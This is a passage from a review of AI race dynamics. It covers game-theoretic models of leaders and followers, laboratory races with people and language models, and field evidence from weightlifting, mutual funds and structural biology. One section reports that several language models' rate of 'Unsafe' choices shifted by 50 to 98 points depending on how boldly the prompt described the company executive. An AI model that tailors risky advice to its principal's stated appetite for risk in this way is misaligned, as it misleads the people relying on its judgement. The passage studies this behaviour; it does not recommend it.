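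Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. A follower that slows down takes longer to catch up, which makes waiting less attractive to the leader. A new calculation with a constant hazard of 0.9 and a lead of 0.1 shows how this can change the leader's choice. In this calculation, the leader starts at the safety threshold, and the follower moves at a fixed speed unless it catches up, after which both firms pace.

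| Follower's speed while behind | Leader's payoff from waiting | Leader's payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| Three quarters | 0.376 | 0.377 |
| Stopped for good | 0.500 | 0.526 |

A slower follower raises the leader's payoff whether the leader races or waits, but it raises the payoff from racing more. A leader at the threshold never switches from racing to pacing because the follower stops for good. If the hazard is above 1, the leader would pace even if the follower had not stopped, and if it is below 1, the leader races against a stopped follower.

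The disagreement comes mainly from different assumptions about why the leader hurries. In the argument for pausing from behind, the leader hurries because the follower might overtake it, so it can slow down when the follower stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader also hurries because a more capable model earns more, and that incentive remains after the follower stops. The two also differ on what the follower gives up by stopping. If second place is worth nothing, a follower that can't catch up loses nothing by stopping. In the model, second place earns profits, which the follower would give up by stopping even though its progress adds no danger as long as it stays behind.

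A conditional offer works better in the model than an unconditional stop. Suppose the follower promises to pace as long as the leader does, and to race if the leader races. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader at the threshold then gets 0.4 per unit of its initial profits from pacing and 0.345 from racing. The same figures apply to the follower, so both would keep to the arrangement if they could see each other's speed. Because the leader keeps its lead, the offer works even when the lead is too long for the leader to give up. The paper considers agreements to pace only between tied firms, but its reasoning extends to this case.

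*Racing to Ruin* is more favourable to stopping first, because in its model a firm that stops gives its rival less reason to continue. In one example, firms compete for shares of a market, and the hazard grows as the technology advances. With one set of figures, neither firm stops until the technology reaches a level of 3.5, by which point the chance that a disaster has occurred is 78%. If one firm stopped for good at a level of 1, the other would stop at 2.3, and the chance of disaster would fall to 54%. The second firm would stop earlier because it would already have most of the market.

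With those figures, however, neither firm wants to make this sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh find that one firm stops early only if a small lead brings a much larger share of the market. The case for stopping first is therefore strongest when the winner takes nearly everything, as the argument for pausing from behind assumes. That assumption may fit a state that wants a decisive military advantage and knows it can't catch up, but it fits companies with paying customers much less well.

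### Waiting to learn

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms earn profits as they advance. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead has two states compete for a single strategic advantage, which goes to the first to deploy a technology successfully. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with some chance of moving up a level in each period. In every period, it can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy an older version that it understands better. The most capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, unless the state has reached level 3, where it can deploy safely. Enmity means the same as in the 2013 race.

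If two states tied at level 2 both wait until one of them can deploy safely, each has an even chance of winning and an expected loss of e/2. A state that deploys the older version now might end the race immediately and avoid that loss, but it risks a disaster. Early deployment is therefore worthwhile if e/2, multiplied by the chance that the attempt ends the race, is larger than the chance that it causes a disaster.

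A follower at level 1 has a harder choice, because it barely understands the only version it can use. It waits if enmity is moderate or its technology is unlikely to work. But if enmity is high and its technology has a fair chance of working, it gambles. The race is then more dangerous than it would be if the follower caught up, since a state with more knowledge can deploy an equally capable version more safely.

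In a new calculation using figures from one of the paper's examples, a follower's attempt has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. At an enmity of 0.95, the follower deploys anyway because losing is almost as bad for it as a disaster. The overall chance of disaster is then 41%, compared with 7% if the two states are tied. At an enmity of 0.5, the follower waits, and the chance of disaster is about 7% whether or not the states are tied.

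In this race the follower can cause the disaster itself, whereas in the 2013 race a desperate follower matters mainly because the leader takes more risk to stay ahead of it. A longer head start helps if it leaves the follower with technology too weak to be worth deploying, but a follower that is only somewhat behind can be more dangerous than one that is level with the leader. Stafford and colleagues mention that other countries could reduce the danger by helping the follower catch up or helping the leader get further ahead. They would rather reduce enmity, because lower enmity never makes this race more dangerous.

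In this model, safety research can make disaster more likely. Suppose two tied states have an enmity of 0.3, with the other figures taken from another of the paper's examples. If the most capable version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster per attempt, they can both settle on the older version, and the overall chance of disaster is 9%. If research cuts the 22% to 20%, both states switch to the most capable version, and the overall chance rises to 21%. Further safety improvements lower it again, but the most capable version would have to become more than twice as safe to bring the overall chance back to 9%.

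### Deploying before the rival does

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the size of a shared disaster doesn't deter deployment at all. In its model, two equal players can each deploy AGI at any time. The first to deploy pays a cost and wins the prize if its AGI is safe. If it isn't safe, both players suffer the same disaster.

Suppose that the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, a disaster costs each player 200, and the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe. The first player to deploy expects

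0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60.

If its rival deploys first, the developer expects −100, since it faces the same 50% chance of losing 200 and has no chance of the prize. It therefore deploys, although it would be better off if nobody did. If the disaster were twice as bad, the developer would expect −160 from deploying first and −200 if its rival did, so deploying first would still be better by 40. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With these figures, it runs from 20 to 220, and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

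A player that trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI is 60% likely to be safe and its rival's only 50%, deploying first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 20. This reduction exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. In this case, a worse potential disaster gives it more reason to deploy.

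The harm from the disaster cancels out only because Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now. It would affect the player's choice if the player thought its rival might also wait. Tan defends the comparison by arguing that the race is already under way and each side expects the other to accelerate. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are also already racing, but they can see a rival slow down and respond, so a large enough hazard restrains them.

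Sharing the prize would make it less urgent to deploy first. By Tan's formulas, the suicide region in this example disappears if the loser receives about 48% of the prize. Tan also proposes making whoever deploys first liable for twice the loss the disaster causes one player, but accepts that nobody could enforce this liability after an existential disaster.

Tan's model has no head start because its players are equal, but one is easy to add. If the follower needed two more years before it could deploy, the leader could spend almost all of that time on safety research without losing the race. Tan assumes that safety research has diminishing returns. If seven years of research made the AGI 50% likely to be safe, two more years would raise that to about 59%. The leader's expected payoff would improve from −60 to about −33, which is still worse than if nobody deployed.

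## Experiments with people and language models

The models differ on the effect of head starts largely because they make different assumptions about how each side responds to the other. Laboratory races can test some of these assumptions on a small scale. The experiment by Domingos and Han comes closest to an AGI race, but both of its preregistered hypotheses failed. Before collecting data, they had recorded their predictions that participants would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Their findings about race position come from exploratory analyses run after these results, so they need confirmation from a new experiment.

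### The race and its payoffs

Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them at random. Each played a company and chose between Safe (1 step) and Unsafe (1.5 steps). The two chose at the same time, then saw each other's move, progress and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds. The prize was 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it.

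Each Unsafe move raised the player's own risk of a setback. The final risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds ran a 20% risk. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race, but it could only happen to a player who won or tied.

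The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. In a simple comparison, the 10% group chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others. But Domingos and Han added that group only after seeing how the other participants behaved. About 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The differences between the groups are no longer significant once the analysis controls for nationality and the course of the race.

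### How people responded to a lead

Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, which was the clearest pattern in the main regression. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was roughly level, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607). A separate regression that allows some pairs to be less safe than others throughout gives a factor of only 1.3, just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent response to rivals may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs, although players who copy each other would also produce such differences.

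According to the abstract, being ahead reduces Unsafe play and falling behind increases it, but the regression shows this clearly only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. The table gives the estimate for each combination of previous moves, calculated by adding the published coefficients.

| Previous moves | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 26% lower |
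| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
| Both Unsafe | 23% higher |

The estimate for two Safe moves, a coefficient of −0.296, is barely significant (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first-round choice, it is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the regression adds 0.466 to the coefficient, which makes it positive. Since participants chose Unsafe in more than half of their decisions, the abstract's wording fits only a minority of the situations they faced. When the regression uses a single coefficient for position in all situations, that coefficient is slightly positive but not significant, so being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play.

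This doesn't mean that a lead makes people reckless. Both players started level, and a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. People who prefer Unsafe therefore tend to end up in front, and they may keep choosing it whatever their position. The first-round choice partly reflects this preference, which may be why the estimated effect of a lead becomes more negative when the regression includes that choice. To separate the effect of a lead from the preference that produced it, an experimenter would have to give some players a head start at random.

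The regressions also explain little of what people did. *Humans Are More Diverse*, the study that had language models play the same game, predicted people's next choices from the previous moves, the gap, the maximum risk and the round number. The predictions had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for Safe and Unsafe choices) of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A follower with nothing to fear

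In the theory with a known head start, a follower holds back because overtaking would make a disaster more likely for both sides. Domingos and Han's experiment can't test this because losers always kept their earnings, even if the winner suffered a setback.

The payoffs also gave followers a reason to choose Unsafe besides catching up. An Unsafe move earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one in every round, whatever the rival did. A player who expected to lose could take these extra points without expecting to face the accumulated risk. If the rival kept choosing Unsafe, the follower could not catch up, and its best choice was to keep taking the extra points. A follower who had given up would therefore behave exactly like one gambling to win. In most of the theoretical models these are opposite responses, because a follower that gives up lets the leader ease off.

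At the highest risk level, losing the race could give a player a higher expected score than winning it. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, while the other starts with Safe and then copies its rival's previous move. The copier stays half a step behind and has an expected score of about 17 points over nine rounds. The player who always chooses Unsafe wins the race but has a 90% risk of losing everything, so its expected score is about 12. These figures are a new calculation from the game's rules, but Domingos and Han also make the general point that deliberately staying behind can be safer.

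The experiment also differs from a race with low enmity because the prize was so large. A player who always chose Safe against an Unsafe rival could expect about 5 points, compared with about 122 for a winner who avoided a setback. Even if the experiment had included a shared disaster, participants would have had almost as much to lose from defeat as from the disaster.

### Which strategies pay

Domingos and Han first compare two fixed strategies, always Safe and always Unsafe. Two Safe players expect 59 points each, and two Unsafe players each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback. If only one player is Unsafe, it expects 121.6 points multiplied by that chance, and the Safe player expects 5.4. Both playing Safe is an equilibrium if the maximum risk is at least 51.5%, and both playing Unsafe is an equilibrium if it is at most 92.1%. In the 60% and 90% groups, both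 conditions hold, so a player does best by matching the rival's strategy.

These thresholds apply only if players can't change course during the race. If they can, a player facing an always-Safe rival can choose Unsafe once, gain half a step, and then play Safe to the end. A new calculation puts the risk of a setback from doing this at only about 12%, even in the 90% group, and the expected payoff at about 97 points instead of 59. Always Safe is therefore never an equilibrium in the wider game that Domingos and Han analyse, which adds two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other. A rival that copies can respond to a single Unsafe move by playing Unsafe in the next round and drawing level, which removes most of the reward for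 the first Unsafe move.

This analysis builds on *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which models a population of developers who tend to copy the strategy that earns the most but occasionally make errors. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one and has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than income along the way, and two thresholds determine the outcome.

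Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, so their prize is worth s times as much per unit of time. Each keeps it with probability 1 − p. Safety is better for both when s(1 − p) < 1, that is, when p > 1 − 1/s.

Individual developers are harder to persuade to be safe. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, an average of one quarter. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, an average of three quarters, which is multiplied by s(1 − p). A safe developer therefore does better on average only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

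With a speed advantage of 1.5, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers act unsafely even though they would all be better off if they all acted safely. Below 33%, acting unsafely leaves them better off, so Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm. They report the same pattern when setbacks hurt both developers. In a very long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, so safe strategies can win out at risk levels where unsafe ones would dominate a short race.

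In Domingos and Han's experiment, the first threshold is the 13% mentioned earlier, and the same comparison of individual payoffs puts the second at about 66%. The 10% group is therefore in the range where Unsafe play is better for both players, the 60% group is where they face a dilemma, and the 90% group is where safe play should be the better choice. Theory predicts the biggest change in behaviour between 60% and 90%, but behaviour did not change between those two groups. Domingos and Han's version of the model predicts Unsafe play about 98% of the time at 60% risk and 2% at 90% when players copy success fairly reliably. It comes close to the actual figures only if players respond weakly to payoffs and often switch strategy at random.

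None of the strategies in either model depends on who is ahead. A conditional player looks only at the rival's last move, so it treats a rival five steps ahead the same as one five steps behind. Domingos and Han use the conditional strategies as rough stand-ins for responses to being ahead or behind. The model can therefore help explain why Unsafe play spreads from one player to the other, but it isn't independent evidence that falling behind causes Unsafe play.

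### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), whose authors include Domingos and Han, had seven language models play this game. In the two-player races, each model played against a copy of itself. The study first tested whether a language model could follow the game, but it reports these checks for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not one of the seven. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. It correctly worked out the state of the race from the moves so far only 37% of the time, and expected payoffs only 17% of the time.

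Qwen's choices also depended on details that should have made no difference. When the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected Qwen's play when P stood for Safe but not when Q did. In another test, giving Qwen a summary of the consequences of each possible move raised its rate of Unsafe play from 52% to 61%. Larger models may follow the game much better, but the researchers didn't establish this for the seven they compared with people.

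The seven language models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe and in what best predicted their choices. To identify these predictors, the researchers trained a separate statistical model on each language model's decisions, and another on the human participants' decisions, and calculated how much each statistical model's predictions relied on each piece of information. The table gives the results for the gap between the players and for the rival's previous move.

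| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Weight of the gap | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 14% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 44% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 13% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 27% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 0% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 4% | 51% |

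GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but the gap carried more weight in predicting its moves, and the rival's last move carried much less. Similar average rates of Unsafe play are therefore weak evidence that a language model would respond to a lead as a person would. The weights don't show whether being ahead makes Unsafe play more or less likely, and some of them are unreliable. For example, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe so rarely that the statistical model identified those choices no better than guessing would, even though the gap carried more weight for it than for any other player.

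Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every round at the lowest risk level, 10%, and almost never at higher levels. Its two copies made the same choices, so neither got ahead, and the zero weight on the gap doesn't show how it would have responded to a lead. The rival's last move has a high weight only because it indicates the risk level. This behaviour happens to be the best strategy for two players who always match each other. At 10% risk, each expects 61 points if both always choose Unsafe and 59 if both always choose Safe, while at higher levels always choosing Safe is better. People chose Unsafe more than half the time at every level.

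Races with three to five players allow a more direct comparison of risk-taking by position, but the study reports this for only two models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead, and in 33% when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84% and 87%. GPT-5-nano's behaviour fits the idea that followers take more risks, but as in the human experiment, positions were not assigned at random.

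The pattern reversed for GPT-5-nano when its instructions described the company's executive as willing to take large risks. It then chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. The researchers suggest this happened because the copies that had chosen Unsafe more often had moved into the lead. The description of the executive had a far larger effect than position. Across the models given the full range of descriptions, replacing the most cautious executive with the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a company let such a model help decide how fast to develop AI, the company's description of its own attitude to risk might affect the model's advice more than whether the company was ahead.

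### Leads in other laboratory contests

Older tournament experiments test whether a trailing competitor prefers a long shot. In *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournaments with Interim Performance Feedback* (Lee, 2012), pairs of participants competed over 24 rounds. In each round they played three simple guessing games, each with about an even chance of winning. Before playing, they chose between one point for every win and nine points for winning all three games. The second option averages about 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 for the first, but it lets a player who is behind catch up quickly. A player who is four points down in the last round can't win with the first option and has a one in eight chance with the second.

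Players who were behind took the long shot 74% of the time when it was the right choice in theory. When the steady option was the right choice, players chose it 95% of the time. Luck largely decided the guessing games, so a lead in this experiment is weaker evidence of a player's habits than a lead in Domingos and Han's race. This makes the effect of position easier to believe. Players who could no longer win also mostly took the long shot, although it could not change the result. The long shot is sometimes the right choice in theory for a leader who is a few points short of certain victory, but leaders mostly didn't take it.

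A leader's best response also depends on whether the two sides' gambles tend to succeed together. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) had two players choose between a safe and a risky strategy, and varied how closely the players' results from the risky one were correlated. Their theory predicted that risk-taking would depend heavily on both this correlation and the size of the lead, and participants mostly behaved that way.

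A new example shows why the correlation between the two players' gambles matters. Suppose the leader is 1 point ahead, and a gamble changes a player's score by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If only the follower gambles, it wins 31% of the time. If both gamble and their results are independent, the follower wins 36% of the time, so the leader should play safe. But if both gambles always produce the same result, the leader can copy the follower and be certain of winning. In this example, the leader should copy whenever the correlation is above one half. Two AI developers that rely on the same research methods might have results this correlated. If the methods are also dangerous, a follower's gamble could push the leader to take the same risk, much as the leader in the 2013 race adds risk to match its rival.

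*Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) reviews other experiments in which leaders play safe and followers take more risk. One of them, by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler, suggests that playing safe can itself be dangerous. Participants who were ahead moved towards investments that usually do slightly better than average, which protects a lead, but occasionally do very badly. Those who were behind preferred investments that usually do slightly worse than average but occasionally do very well. The leader in an AGI race makes a similar choice to protect its lead when it accepts some risk of disaster to be sure of staying in front. The participants behaved this way even when their pay didn't depend on their rank, so they may have cared about being ahead for its own sake.

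Brookins and colleagues cite two experiments with less clear-cut results. In one, less able participants chose riskier strategies only when the task was simple. In the other, people took more risk after learning that they earned either more or less than others.

Their own experiment is closer to a choice about safety checks. Participants guessed whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green, and could turn some over first. Turning over more cards made a guess more reliable but left fewer resources for other guesses. When participants knew nothing about one another, those who competed for pay turned over more cards than those whose pay depended only on their own results. When they could see one another's choices and scores, those who competed turned over fewer. Information about rivals may therefore make competitors less cautious, as it does in the theoretical models when capabilities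 are close. But in this task, a wrong guess hurt only the person who made it.

Patent-race experiments measure how hard people compete, and they give mixed support to the theory. *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model. Contrary to the model, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and the relationship between investment and the gap mostly differed from the prediction. Followers also didn't withdraw enough as the gap widened to leave the leader without competition.

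*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports results closer to the theory. Its experimenters decided who started ahead, which Domingos and Han did not do. Effort was highest when the players were tied, lower for leaders and lowest for followers, and players who started behind were less likely to win. Behaviour moved closer to the equilibrium in the second half of the sessions, so inexperience may explain some of the departures from theory in experiments of this kind. Players wasted less effort in races that began with one player ahead than in races that began level. A head start thus made these races less intense, as most of the one-shot models predict, but the players spent only their own resources and had no shared disaster to avoid.

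## Field evidence from other contests

Athletes, fund managers and scientists compete for much larger rewards than participants in an experiment do, and many have spent years learning how to compete. Records of their contests can be used to test the theory's predictions that leaders play safe, followers gamble and close rivals cut corners.

### Caution in front and gambles from behind

It is usually hard to tell from a result how much risk a competitor meant to take, since a bad result may come from a gamble or a mistake. Weightlifting avoids this problem because lifters must announce each weight before they attempt it. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses the announcements of 3,763 lifters at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Lifters get three attempts at each of two kinds of lift, and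 their final score is the sum of their best successful lift of each kind. A heavier weight improves the score if the lift succeeds, but each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points. Lifters face much the same trade-off as developers in the 2013 race model.

Genakos and Pagliero compare each lifter's announcements at different stages of the same competition, as the lifter's rank changes. Comparing different lifters would confuse ability with position, because strong lifters tend to rank highly and also to lift more. In sixth place, lifters announce about 1.8 kg more than they would in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. A simpler estimate, which doesn't correct for the influence of earlier attempts on rank, gives 0.9 kg. The effect shrinks below sixth place, and beyond 17th place lifters take no more risk than leaders.

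The results fit the idea that the leader is cautious and the follower gambles, and also the idea that a follower too far behind stops trying to catch up. Rewards also matter, since among neighbouring places, risk differs most between first and second and between third and fourth, the first place without a medal.

The gaps between lifters also affect the weights they announce. Lifters who are close behind the rival above them and far ahead of the one below announce 1.2 kg more than those with close rivals on both sides. Those in the opposite position announce 1.2 kg less. A large lead over the lifter below thus encourages a lifter to gamble if there is someone to catch, because a failed lift would do little harm. Such a lead would not protect an AI developer whose failure was a disaster. These estimates rest on the 9% of cases in which only one of the two neighbours was close, and they don't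 show how a leader's risk-taking changes as its own lead grows, which is the central question for an AGI race.

The differences in chosen risk are also small, since an extra 1.8 kg lowers the chance of success by only about 2 percentage points. But at any given weight, lifters are at least 10 points less likely to succeed when in first place than when in sixth. Genakos and Pagliero find that tiredness and weaker incentives don't explain this, and suspect psychological pressure. By these estimates, leaders fail more often even though they choose safer lifts. The models of the AGI race assume that developers choose their risk exactly, so they leave out mistakes that a leader might make under pressure.

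Mutual funds offer a test of the follower's gamble because managers can make their returns less predictable without raising the expected return. New money tends to flow to the funds with the best returns in a calendar year (*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, 2024), so a manager who is behind at mid-year has a reason to take more risk. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) examined 334 growth funds between 1976 and 1991 and found that funds losing at mid-year increased the volatility of their returns later in the year by more than winning funds did. The researchers wrote in strategy+business that the effect was much stronger in the last few years of the data, when the media were paying more attention to how funds compared.

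Later researchers questioned how the effect was measured. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that it appears in monthly returns but disappears in daily ones. Monthly figures give a biased estimate of volatility when one day's return helps predict the next.

Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, identified another problem. Ranking funds by their mid-year returns also sorts them by risk. In a rising market, for example, many of the leading funds will be ones that happened to take unusually high risks in the first half of the year. If their risk then falls back to normal, the trailing funds will seem to have increased theirs by comparison, even if no manager reacted to the ranking. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that trailing managers increased their risk. The fund evidence therefore tends to support the follower's gamble, but it is weaker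 than the evidence from weightlifting because researchers have to infer the managers' intentions from returns. It is less informative about the leader's caution, since trailing funds could increase their risk by more than winning funds even if both increased it.

### Whether a lead slows the leader

In several models of patent races, a follower works less hard than the leader or drops out. In the disk-drive industry, however, where firms competed to sell drives with a higher storage density, Lerner (1997) found in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* that firms behind the leader innovated more. Lerner accounted for technological opportunities, firms' access to finance and the turnover of firms. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use.

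Lerner's finding agrees with work by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which a leader gains less from a new product because it replaces some of the leader's own sales. Suppose the leader earns 6 from its current drives and the follower earns 1, and a denser drive would raise the profits of whichever firm launches it to 10. The launch is worth 4 to the leader and 9 to the follower. But the leader has more reason to hurry if it expects that the follower will otherwise launch the drive. If losing the race would cut the leader's profits to 2, launching first is worth 8 to the leader.

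Igami (2013) estimated the strength of these motives among disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established firms had strong reasons to launch before their rivals and much lower costs than new entrants, yet they were slower to innovate. The loss of their existing sales explains at least 51% of the delay. Established firms and newcomers don't correspond exactly to leaders and followers, but the result suggests that a leader may move slowly for reasons unrelated to caution.

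A forum post, *Is AI like disk drives*, discusses whether the rewards for innovation in AI might produce a similar pattern. AI companies also replace their own older models, so a leader might have this reason to slow down between ordinary releases. This reason would matter much less in a race to AGI if AGI were worth far more than current products. If the prize in the example were 1,000 instead of 10, the leader would gain 994 from winning it and the follower 999, so they would have almost the same reason to hurry.

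The disk-drive studies also measure innovation rather than danger. A firm could develop a denser drive without endangering anyone, so a follower that innovated more was not necessarily taking more risk. In an AGI race, a follower that worked harder without cutting safeguards would affect the danger mainly by shortening the leader's head start.

### Cutting corners when a rival may be close

A lifter who misses a lift harms no one else and may help a rival. A fund manager gambles mainly with other people's money. When a scientist rushes, the harm falls partly on everyone who later relies on the result, which is closer to what happens when an AI developer skimps on safety.

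Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, study rushing in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which checks how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data. Authors can't manipulate these measures. Hill and Stein analyse 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. They measure how attractive each project was by predicting how often other scientists would cite it, using only facts available before the work began.

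Among ordinary laboratories, projects at the 90th percentile of attractiveness ended in a race between teams about 10% of the time, compared with about 6% for projects at the 10th percentile. Researchers spent about two and a half months less on the more attractive projects, and the quality of the results was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The lower quality has practical consequences, since about 35% of these laboratories' structures fall short of the resolution that one expert recommends for designing drugs.

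To check whether attractive proteins are just harder to work on, Hill and Stein control for a protein's size, which hardly changes the result. They also compare these results with those of structural-genomics groups, which set out to map a wide range of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they gain less from being first. The quality of their structures also falls as projects become more attractive, but by less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate makes attractive projects more than four months faster and lowers their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider the quality estimate conservative because the structural-genomics groups may compete a little too.

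A survey experiment supports the same explanation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that another team was very probably working on it expected to finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely expected to take 17. The first group's average score for planned quality control was also 3.4% lower, with reductions of 5% to 10% for more substantial steps such as repeating the main experiment. People may not want to admit that they would skip checks, so the survey could understate the effect. A wider survey with 8,237 responses found similar patterns in most other fields.

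These findings concern the threat of a rival, not the size of a lead. Structural biologists work in secret and don't know who is ahead, so they resemble developers who can't see each other's capabilities. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists rush more when rivals tend to start at nearly the same time, but Hill and Stein don't test that prediction. Weightlifting provides some evidence from a contest where everyone can see the gaps. Lifters announced heavier weights when more than half of their competitors were within 10 kg of them, and they were then about 14 percentage points less likely to succeed at a given weight.

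How hard scientists rush should also depend on what they expect to lose by coming second. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) identified 1,611 races in structural biology in which at least two teams had completed the same structure before either result became public. The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner, or about 44% of their combined citations. However, 822 structural biologists surveyed expected the loser to receive 59% fewer citations. They also put the chance of losing the race between submitting a paper and publishing it at 27%, compared with 3% in the data.

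Multiplying the chance of losing by the penalty gives an expected loss of about 16% of citations by the scientists' own estimates, but only 0.6% in reality. The scientists may therefore be rushing to avoid a loss they greatly exaggerate, and AI developers could make the same mistake. In the linear model, a developer acts on the enmity it perceives, so learning that second place was better than it had feared would make the race safer even if nobody's lead changed.

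Some teams lost the race after collecting their data but before completing the structure. They took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost at the very end, and they added more structures and more analysis of what the protein does. A follower that knows it has lost can slow down and do more thorough work, if second place is still worth something.

### How far the findings carry over

In these contests, the loser rarely shares the winner's failure. It seems natural that a shared disaster would make competitors more careful, but in the linear model it has the opposite effect. With an enmity of 0.6 and a head start of 0.2, the leader must run a 67% risk to deter the follower. A new calculation changes only what happens to the loser when the winner fails:

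| If the winner fails | Lowest risk that deters the follower |
|---|---|
| Both get nothing | 67% |
| The loser gets the same as if the winner had succeeded | 40% |
| The loser gets the whole prize | 25% |

A follower that would suffer the same disaster whichever developer caused it has less reason to let the leader go first than one that would escape the leader's failure or even profit from it, because it gives up less by overtaking. Evidence from ordinary contests, where a follower can escape the leader's failure, may therefore understate how much risk a leading AGI developer would take to stay in front. This reasoning assumes that somebody is bound to win. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing does not, and in it a shared danger can restrain both firms.

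The fund managers and biologists also differ from AI developers in that much of the harm they cause falls on people outside the contest. An AI developer would itself suffer in a disaster, so it should be more careful than someone who gambles with other people's money. For smaller failures that mainly hurt its users, its position is closer to a fund manager's.

Most of these competitors also get another chance. Lifters have several attempts and can return for later championships, and fund managers' rankings restart every January. In structural biology, later teams recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing. Doing so usually required a new experiment, and Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

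The chance to recover from a failure encourages risk-taking, while the chance to recover from a defeat discourages it. Enmity is the loss from defeat relative to the loss from disaster, so the two effects cancel out if repetition reduces both losses by the same proportion. If enmity is 0.3 when failure is final, it would double to 0.6 if both sides could recover half of the loss from a failure but none of the loss from a defeat. At a head start of 0.2, the leader's risk would then rise from 33% to 67%. An AGI disaster might allow no recovery, whereas a company that came second might well recover. In that case, AI developers should take less risk than competitors in repeated contests. But if the first developer to build AGI gained a permanent advantage, a defeat might be as hard to recover from as a disaster, and AI developers would not have this reason to be more careful.

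The number of competitors affects leaders and followers differently. A lifter in sixth place can lose places as well as gain them, but the follower in a two-developer race can't fall below second, so it should be more willing to gamble than lifters in the middle of the ranking.

A leader with more rivals usually has a smaller lead over the nearest one. In one version of the 2013 model, capabilities are random and visible to everyone. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead over the nearest rival is one third with two developers and one sixth with five. At an enmity of 0.6, the average chance of disaster rises from 48% with two developers to 72% with five. A leader with only one rival should therefore usually have more room to be careful than one with several. If their leads were the same size, they would have equal room, because in this model only the nearest rival affects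 how much risk the leader must take.

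## What AI developers' leads and conduct show

AI developers' conduct should be the best test of the theory, because they are in the race that the models describe. But the theory's predictions depend on who is ahead and by how much, and the companies keep much of that secret.

### How large the leads are

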